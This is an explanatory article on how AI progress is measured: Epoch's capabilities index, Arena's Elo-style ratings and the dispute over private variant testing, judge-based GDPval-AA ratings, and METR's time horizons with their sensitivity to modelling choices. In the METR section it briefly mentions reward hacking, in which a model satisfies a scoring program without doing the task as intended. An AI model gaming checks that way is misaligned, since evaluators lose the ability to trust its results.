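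In the longer series, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore considerably larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the change felt gradual because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and also point to the sparse early data.

A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. The predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Some errors follow a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability would suggest. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four dimensions to try to capture such differences.

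Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and many combinations of difficulty and slope fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. Middling scores from later models will correct the estimates, which can also change the estimates for linked benchmarks and models.

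### A straight line fits about as well

The logistic curve is itself an assumption. Ho and colleagues tested an alternative in which the score rises in a straight line with capability and stops abruptly at 0% and 100%:

expected score = α(C − D), limited to between 0 and 1

Here D is the capability at which scores first rise above zero. The clipped line has the same number of parameters as the logistic curve and did about as well.

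| Curve | Variation explained (R²) | Mean squared error | Akaike information criterion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Clipped straight line | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

The clipped line has slightly smaller errors, and the logistic curve does slightly better on the information criterion. Both are typically off by roughly 10 percentage points, which is far too much to tell apart curves that nearly coincide in the middle of the range.

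The two formulas give very different estimates of capability gains when scores are near 0% or 100%. In the five-model example, scores on the easy benchmark rise from 50% to 88% and then to 98%. The logistic curve implies that both gains require the same increase in capability, while a straight line implies that the second requires about a quarter as much as the first. An analyst with only this benchmark would find steady progress using the logistic curve and a sharp slowdown using the straight line. Adding a harder benchmark with scores in the middle range reduces the disagreement, because the two formulas give similar estimates there.

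The logistic curve's good fit is therefore weak evidence that it spaces models correctly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that modelling assumptions determine the intervals between ECI scores, as they do for IQ.

### Benchmarks as single items

Classical IRT works with individual questions. Each question i has its own difficulty and slope, and the formula gives the probability that a model answers it correctly:

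probability of a correct answer = σ(αᵢ(C − Dᵢ))

Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item and use only each model's average score on it. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, this reduces about 16,000 right-or-wrong answers per model to one percentage.

One drawback is that a benchmark's true curve may not be logistic, even if every question's curve is. If half of a benchmark's questions had a difficulty of 1 and half a difficulty of 5, all with a slope of 2, the five models would score 6%, 25%, 44%, 50% and 56%, as in the average of two such tests in the previous section. In log-odds, the first yearly gain is about seven times the last, so an analyst with only the average would infer a drastic slowdown. Question-level results would show two groups of questions, one nearly solved and the other mostly unsolved, and the fit would recover equal steps.

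An average also doesn't show how many questions it is based on, and the least-squares fit gives a percentage from 16,000 questions no more weight than one from a few dozen. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the answers would be the same.

Faulty questions are another problem. If strong models keep failing a question that weak models answer correctly, its answer key is probably wrong, and question-level IRT would give the question a slope near or below zero. In a benchmark average, such faults appear only as a ceiling below 100%, which Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for. The formula also has no floor for lucky guesses. Educational testers often add one as a third parameter, while Epoch normalises scores before deciding which models qualify for the ECI.

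Ho and colleagues accepted these losses because many benchmarks have no published question-level results. They cite five earlier attempts to apply IRT to AI benchmarks, and argue that using averages let them cover many more benchmarks over a much wider range of difficulty. This is a reasonable trade-off for studying a long trend, because detailed data on a few benchmarks from the same period would measure those years precisely but leave the rest of the series unconnected. Question-level IRT also has a weakness, because it usually assumes that success on one question is unrelated to success on the next once capability is taken into account. A faulty scaffold that affects a whole test run breaks this assumption and makes the results look more certain than they are.

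### The ECI and its Bayesian revision

The ECI applies the same formula to data that Epoch keeps updating. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic publishes a variant that adds its internal benchmarks, as AB Statistical Consulting describes in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method keeps the same equation for the expected score but treats noise differently, and it produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one.

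Ordinary least squares treats a miss of 5 percentage points as equally serious at every level. Epoch now describes the scatter of scores around the expected score with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation shrinks towards both ends:

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Each benchmark has its own s, so a noisy benchmark has less influence than a reliable one. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. Scoring 5 points below expectation is therefore much more surprising when the expected score is 99% than when it is 50%.

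A Bayesian method also needs priors, which are assumptions about how plausible each value is before seeing the scores. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range (−50 to 50 on a raw scale), so they favour no particular value within it. The fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes and noise usually vary. A benchmark with only a few scores then gets a slope close to the typical one unless those scores are strong evidence for a different slope. This makes the thin links between benchmarks less erratic, but it assumes that a new benchmark resembles the old ones.

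The ECI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation. It then keeps all of that model's scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

The fitting program then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each in proportion to how plausible it is given the scores and the priors. Epoch rescales each set so that the two anchor models get their fixed scores. A model's ECI is its average over all the sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the formula and priors are right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying in that interval. The error bars in the earlier work of Ho and colleagues showed how far a capability could move before the fitting error grew by 5%, so they can't be read as a probability in this way.

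The two anchor models have no interval because they score exactly 130 and 150 in every set, not because Epoch has measured them perfectly. Any uncertainty about their capabilities becomes uncertainty about the position of the zero and the size of a point, which affects every other model's score. Models far above GPT-5 are affected most, since the effect of an error in the size of a point grows with distance from the anchors.

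The sets can also be used to compare two models directly. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of sets in which its estimated capability is higher. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cruder test, because an error in a shared benchmark's difficulty shifts both estimates in the same direction and hardly affects the gap between them.

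The beta distribution can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objected, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that this choice affects the results. Log-odds are 6.9 at 99.9% but 4.6 at 99%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, this difference corresponds to 11 ECI points if a model's capability is estimated from that score alone. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the cut-off matters more as perfect scores become common.

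The switch changed scores by only about 1 ECI point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and Bogaart and colleagues say that no frontier model's score changed notably. That average excludes weaker models, which form the early part of any long trend.

Routine data updates can change scores more than the change of method. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so new results can move a model's score even when its own results haven't changed. GPT-6 Astra's ECI was 166 in mid-September and 169 by 11 November. Since the new method barely moved frontier scores, most of that rise probably came from new data. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 beat the previous record by 5 points in the November figures, but comparing it with Astra's September score would give a gap of 8.

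## What can Elo-style ratings say about progress over time?

Elo-style ratings need only a record of which of two models did better in each comparison, not benchmark scores. The ratings have no maximum, so in principle they could track progress for as long as someone keeps comparing models.

### From win probabilities to rating points

Most of these ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that

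probability that i beats j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A competitor with twice another's strength therefore has odds of 2 to 1 against it. Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = e^(θᵢ), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pᵢ gives

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The Elo formula is the Rasch formula with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty, so answering a question correctly is mathematically the same as winning a game.

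An Elo rating R expresses the same strength in a different unit. It equals 400 × log₁₀(pᵢ) plus a constant, so

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / 400))

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger model | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

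In the five-model example, each extra unit of capability adds 2 to a model's log-odds on either benchmark. If head-to-head odds follow the same logistic rule, each model beats its predecessor with odds of e², or 7.4 to 1, which is a gap of 347 Elo points. With Model A at 1,000, the other four would rate 1,347, 1,695, 2,042 and 2,390. The ratings rise in a straight line, as capability does in the example.

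### How Arena collects votes and fits ratings

The best-known ratings of AI models come from Arena, a site that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both bad", after which the site reveals the models' names. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

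*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes the calculation as a logistic regression. The data for each vote record which models were on the left and right and which one won. The regression finds the ratings that make the full set of votes most likely. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has given each vote from a common pairing less weight since July 2025, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit.

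Chess federations update ratings after each game, by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected result. With K at 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points. This suits players whose strength changes, but a released model normally stays the same, so there is no reason to give its recent games extra weight. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that game-by-game updates never settle on the true ratings, whereas fitting all games together, as in a Bradley–Terry fit, does, provided that true ratings exist. University of Michigan Engineering (2025) reports a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on settings such as K, which the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't have.

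### Why old ratings move

As in IRT, only the differences between ratings matter, so publishers set the level by pinning one model to a chosen score. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, for example, holds Mixtral 8x7B, an old open-weights model, at 1,114 in its charts of ratings over time. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* doesn't use the site's anchor and rates OpenAI's o3 at 1,079, while the public leaderboard rates it well above 1,380.

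Anchoring the scale to one model makes separate fits comparable only if that model's performance relative to the other models stays the same. Suppose Mixtral is the anchor and starts losing more often because visitors ask harder questions. Its score is fixed, so every other rating rises, say by 20 points. An analyst who plots each model's rating as of its launch day will then see 20 points of progress that didn't come from better models. Taking all the ratings from one current table avoids this problem.

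Refitting can also change the gaps between old models. Suppose X beats Y in 64% of votes, a gap of 100 points. A new model, Z, then beats both X and Y in 64% of votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Z's lead over X implies that it should beat Y in 76% of votes, so no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best-fitting ratings put X only 67 points ahead of Y, even though there are no new votes between X and Y.

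The shifts in ratings are small but can exceed the gaps between leading models. In about September 2026, Arena rated Muse Spark 1.2 at 1,500 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,493. By late November they had swapped places, at 1,493 and 1,498.

### The recent Arena trend

Gemini 4 Carbon led the November table with a rating of 1,527. The best model from February, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting, had 1,503. The frontier had risen by 24 points in about nine months, and the formula predicts that voters would choose the new leader over the old one only 53% of the time.

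The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ranks 307th, among models rated between roughly 1,280 and 1,305. From March 2023 to February 2026, the frontier gained about 70 points a year, compared with about 30 a year since. An analyst with only this table would conclude that progress had slowed by more than half. In September, however, Epoch AI found that the frontier of reasoning models was still rising linearly on the ECI.

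The leaderboard is meant to show which model is best at everyday chat, where there may be little room left for improvement. If both answers to an easy request are good, a vote between them reflects taste or chance. Suppose a new model has a true lead of 400 points on hard prompts and no lead on easy ones, where votes split evenly. Its overall lead is 151 points if half of the prompts are easy, but only 28 points if 90% are. As models improve, more prompts become easy in this sense, so equal improvements produce smaller and smaller gains in rating. Consistent with this, Arena reports that models are separated more sharply on a leaderboard it introduced in November 2025, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts that require the most expertise.

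A slope of 70 points a year means voters would prefer this year's best model to last year's in 60% of comparisons. It doesn't show how many more tasks the new model can do. By the same formula, the November leader would beat the original GPT-4 in about four out of five votes, a modest lead given how far apart the two are on difficult benchmarks.

### Changing prompts, styles and opponents

Interpreting a trend in ratings also requires assuming that the votes measure the same thing throughout, but Arena's prompts have changed considerably. LMArena found a substantial rise in hard prompts and coding in data from April to July 2025, when they made up 37% and 26% of prompts. It also found a fall in prompts that test instruction following, but attributed most of this to a new classifier that labels fewer prompts that way.

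Changes to the site affect some models' ratings differently from others'. When Arena began to allow follow-up questions after a vote, about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it converts into battles partway through. These sessions involve longer and harder prompts. They also introduced two biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression.

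Style is a more persistent problem, because voters may reward long or attractively formatted answers. Li and colleagues correct for this by adding style to the formula:

log-odds of a win = difference in strength + γ × difference in style

The regression estimates γ, the effect of style, together with the models' strengths. The style difference for length is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested, which also included headers, bold text and lists. After the correction, GPT-4o mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

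This matters for trends because style changes between model generations. Arena has observed that newer models seem more emotionally expressive, and it later added emoji and sentiment to its style correction. Without the correction, part of the rise in ratings could come from models learning which styles voters like. But the correction may remove some real progress. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that their data can't separate the two effects.

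Retiring old models weakens the links between generations. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 243 public models on Arena and found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles without an announcement, while the official list of retired models had 47. Old votes still count, but the rating gap between GPT-4 and today's leader depends on a chain of intermediate opponents, and voters made the earliest comparisons in that chain on prompts from 2023. IRT has the same weakness when benchmarks overlap little. Arena now keeps a public list of every model it retires.

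### The dispute over private testing

Arena lets developers test anonymous variants before a release and publishes scores only for models that become public. In their best-known finding, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, because the top-scoring variant tends to be lucky as well as good. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants added about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B to the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

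LMArena disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also notes that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is consistent with noise. This is correct, but the concern remains, because the inflation comes from selecting the higher of two noisy scores.

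The two estimates differ mainly because LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulates identical submissions, whereas Singh and colleagues simulate variants that differ in quality. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies that variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The best of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of only 5. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant that Arena's voters like most. LMArena regards choosing variants this way as a legitimate use of the site.

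That second part can still mislead people about capability. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Arena also added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Private testing's effect on a trend depends on whether the practice has grown. If every developer had always tested 20 variants, the whole curve would be higher but its slope would be the same. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, moving from one variant to 20 would add a one-off 50 points, equal to more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate of 70 points a year. Since September 2025,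 Arena has labelled the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several variants.

### Ratings from work tasks

Pairwise comparisons can also measure performance on longer work. Artificial Analysis rates models on GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations. One task is to produce a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor in the right place. Models can run code and browse the web, and they submit finished files.

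Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company turns these files into ratings. For each comparison, one of three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judges two anonymous submissions for the same task. After an initial round of varied pairings, the system mostly matches models with similar ratings, because close contests are the most informative. The company then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 and counts each tie as half a win for each side.

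In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a rating of 1,866 (±26). Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier, had 1,730. The 136-point gap implies that the newer model's work would beat the older model's 69% of the time, and it is far larger than the rise in Arena's frontier over nine months.

The two systems disagree about individual models too.

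| Model | Arena text rating | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,527 (1st) | 1,733 (14th) |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 1,512 (4th) | 1,770 (8th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,502 (8th) | 1,830 (6th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,502 (9th) | 1,767 (9th) |

Fable 5.2 has the same Arena rating as Fable 5.1 but is rated 63 points higher on GDPval-AA. A given point gap implies the same odds of winning on both scales, but the contests are different. Ratings also depend on test settings. Lowering Fable 5.2's effort by one level, from max to xhigh, reduces its GDPval-AA rating by 77 points, which is more than it gained over Fable 5.1.

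GDPval-AA has also changed its scale. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a June 2026 revision set the work of human experts at about 1,000 points. If that baseline still applies, Opus 5.5's rating of 1,866 implies odds of almost 150 to 1 that it would beat the experts. These odds would come largely from combining a chain of closer contests, so they would depend heavily on the logistic rule.

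### Ties and weak judges

Counting ties as half-wins can reintroduce the saturation that ratings seem to avoid. Suppose neighbouring models in the five-model example answer the same questions from the easy benchmark, and a model wins when it is right and its opponent is wrong. The table gives the rating gap that each pair's results imply.

| Pair | Gap if ties are ignored | Gap if ties are half-wins |
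|---|---|---|
| A and B | 347 | 139 |
| B and C | 347 | 139 |
| C and D | 347 | 35 |
| D and E | 347 | 5 |

Models D and E tie on 98% of the questions because both are nearly always right. Ignoring ties recovers the steady progress exactly, although it leaves so few results that the estimate would be noisy. Counting ties as half-wins makes progress appear to plateau. Neither treatment is wrong, since a user choosing between D and E for these questions would notice almost no difference. But only ignoring ties measures the gap in capability that the example assumes.

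A judge that can't tell good work from very good work also compresses ratings. For AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis now estimates the quality of its judges and corrects for it with a method called Crowd-BT. If a judge follows the true odds with probability q and reverses them otherwise, then

observed win probability = q × true probability + (1 − q) × (1 − true probability)

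When q is 80%, a true gap of 400 points appears as 187, and no gap can appear larger than 241. Artificial Analysis says the correction changed AA-Briefcase ratings but largely preserved the order of the models. GDPval-AA still uses the plain Bradley–Terry fit, and 14 entries on its leaderboard now have higher ratings than Claude Opus 5, one of its judges.

If the models being judged improve while the judges stay the same, q may fall. A true gain of 100 points would appear as 79 points with q at 90% and as 39 with q at 70%, so if q fell from 90% to 70%, steady progress would seem to slow by half. Replacing the judges with better ones would then make progress seem to speed up.

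## How are time horizons estimated, and how far do modelling choices move them?

Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours of human work, whereas Elo-style ratings and IRT scores have an arbitrary zero and unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, mainly reports the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks on which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Models are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time a model can work on its own, though people often mistake it for that.

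### From timed humans to a horizon

To estimate time horizons, METR first times professionals it hires in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success in the original study, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

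METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary mean would be two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

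The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. It combines 66 very short software tasks (SWAA), 157 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (HCAST), and 5 long research-engineering tasks (RE-Bench). The shortest task is about a second long, and the longest is between 20 and 30 hours. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

Each model usually attempts each task six or eight times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

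probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human completion time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The fit weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task rather than 16 times.

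An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a tenth when β is 0.6.

This is the IRT formula with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. Ordinary IRT estimates difficulty from the models' own results, whereas METR sets it in advance from the time humans take. METR also gives each model its own slope, while the ECI gives one to each benchmark. METR can therefore fit every model separately, so a new release never changes an old model's horizon, though it can change that model's ECI or Arena rating. But the method depends on human time being a good measure of how difficult a task is for models.

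In the five-model example, suppose that each extra unit of difficulty quadruples the time a task takes humans, and that the easy benchmark consists of 4-minute tasks and the hard one of 64-minute tasks.

| Year | Model | Success on 4-minute tasks | Success on 64-minute tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 12% | 0% | 1 min | 23 s |
| 1 | B | 50% | 2% | 4 min | 1.5 min |
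| 2 | C | 88% | 12% | 16 min | 6 min |
| 3 | D | 98% | 50% | 1 h 4 min | 24 min |
| 4 | E | 100% | 88% | 4 h 16 min | 1 h 38 min |

The horizon doubles every six months. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so these models would form a straight line.

### The published horizons

METR's original paper, from March 2025, covered twelve models released since 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. The paper used about 170 tasks. METR (2026) introduced the larger suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026.

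METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger task suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report in The Decoder, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer. METR's chart has since carried the warning that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". As of August, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon estimate, and it cautions that its results aren't a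 complete record of the most capable models. A frontier trend based on these results can therefore miss models that set records.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both news accounts give the original chart's doubling time as about four months, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months.

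### How much the March 2026 study moved the estimates

In March 2026, METR published a study of how its time horizons depend on the analyst's choices, partly because it had just corrected a mistake. Its fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

Flattening a curve shifts the estimated horizons of strong and weak models in opposite directions. A strong model passes most of the suite, so nearly all the evidence comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the suite, so most of its evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore tended to raise recent horizons and lower early ones, which made progress look faster than the data implied.

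The table below gives the size of this correction and of the other changes that METR tried.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Using other success curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Using private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
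| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower at the frontier, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
| Dropping the family weights or the SWAA tasks | Less than 10% either way | Less than 10% either way |

Most of the changes lower the 50% horizons of the newest models. METR found that the estimates generally stay within the published confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is a weak test. The intervals come from a bootstrap, in which METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve each time. They show how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite, but they don't account for errors in the human times or uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

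METR tried about ten alternative curves. Some allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, some have thicker tails than the logistic, and others follow local averages without assuming a formula. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it.

A logistic curve with a shared slope for all models gave the best predictions. With only a few hundred tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model evidently adds more noise than information. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better on all but one of 12 measures. These results are a good reason to prefer the lower figure, although METR's headline estimate for Opus 4.6 used separate slopes.

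The 80% horizon moves more than the 50% horizon because it depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. In a January 2026 list of the method's limitations, METR says that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement. A curve with two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately, so better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

### Why better results on short tasks gave a shorter horizon

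In the March study, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Strangely, this lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The fit scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each outcome, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the score sharply. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. The logistic curve has no other way to account for these failures, so the fit flattens the whole curve, which raises the predicted probability of failure on trivial tasks.

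The approximate success rates below follow from the 50% and 80% horizons before and after the change.

| Human time for the task | Fit to the real results | Fit with every task under 15 minutes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours. Beyond that point, the second curve predicts less success, even though the model's results on long tasks are the same. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours and few above 16, which is too little data to constrain the curve at the long end, so failures on one-minute tasks can change its predictions for day-long ones. METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon is closest to the longest tasks in the suite.

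This is a serious fault in a measure of progress, because a model can improve on some tasks, get no worse on any other and still receive a lower horizon. Conversely, careless mistakes on easy tasks can raise the horizon of a model whose horizon is already close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Averages and the one-parameter Rasch model can't produce such reversals when every model attempts the same tasks.

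### A few long tasks

Critics of the chart object that a handful of tasks determine its newest points. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which supports the objection. The public tasks include one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five in RE-Bench.

Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. Success rose from 0% to 100% on one task, training a small chat model, and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, such as the RE-Bench tasks, and suspects that the drop illustrates how much a few tasks can matter.

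That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the short-term trend very uncertain. Cotra gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. An increase from 5 hours to 12 in that time means the horizon doubled every two months. If Opus 4.5's horizon is also about five hours on the private tasks, an increase to 7 hours 11 minutes means it doubled about every five months. The choice of tasks therefore more than doubles the estimated doubling time, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

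The same choice has little effect on the average doubling time over a long period. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 12 hours takes more than 14 doublings. Cutting the last horizon by 40% removes about three quarters of a doubling, so the average doubling time lengthens by only 5%.

In its January list, METR answers the small-sample criticism by saying that the important number was always the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, rather than any particular model's horizon. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to a trend that spans several orders of magnitude. METR also says that it chose quality over quantity because building tasks and timing people on them are very expensive. It concedes that the number of tasks was "originally fine but is now becoming a problem", since the suite has too few long tasks for new models.

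The list gives Opus 4.5 as an example of the resulting imprecision. Its published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the list's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. As with the ECI, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, but the author still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

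More attempts per task wouldn't make the horizon estimate much more precise, because a model tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent and the fitted success rates were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have unanimous results. The observed share is 83%. A more precise estimate therefore requires new tasks.

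### How long tasks really take

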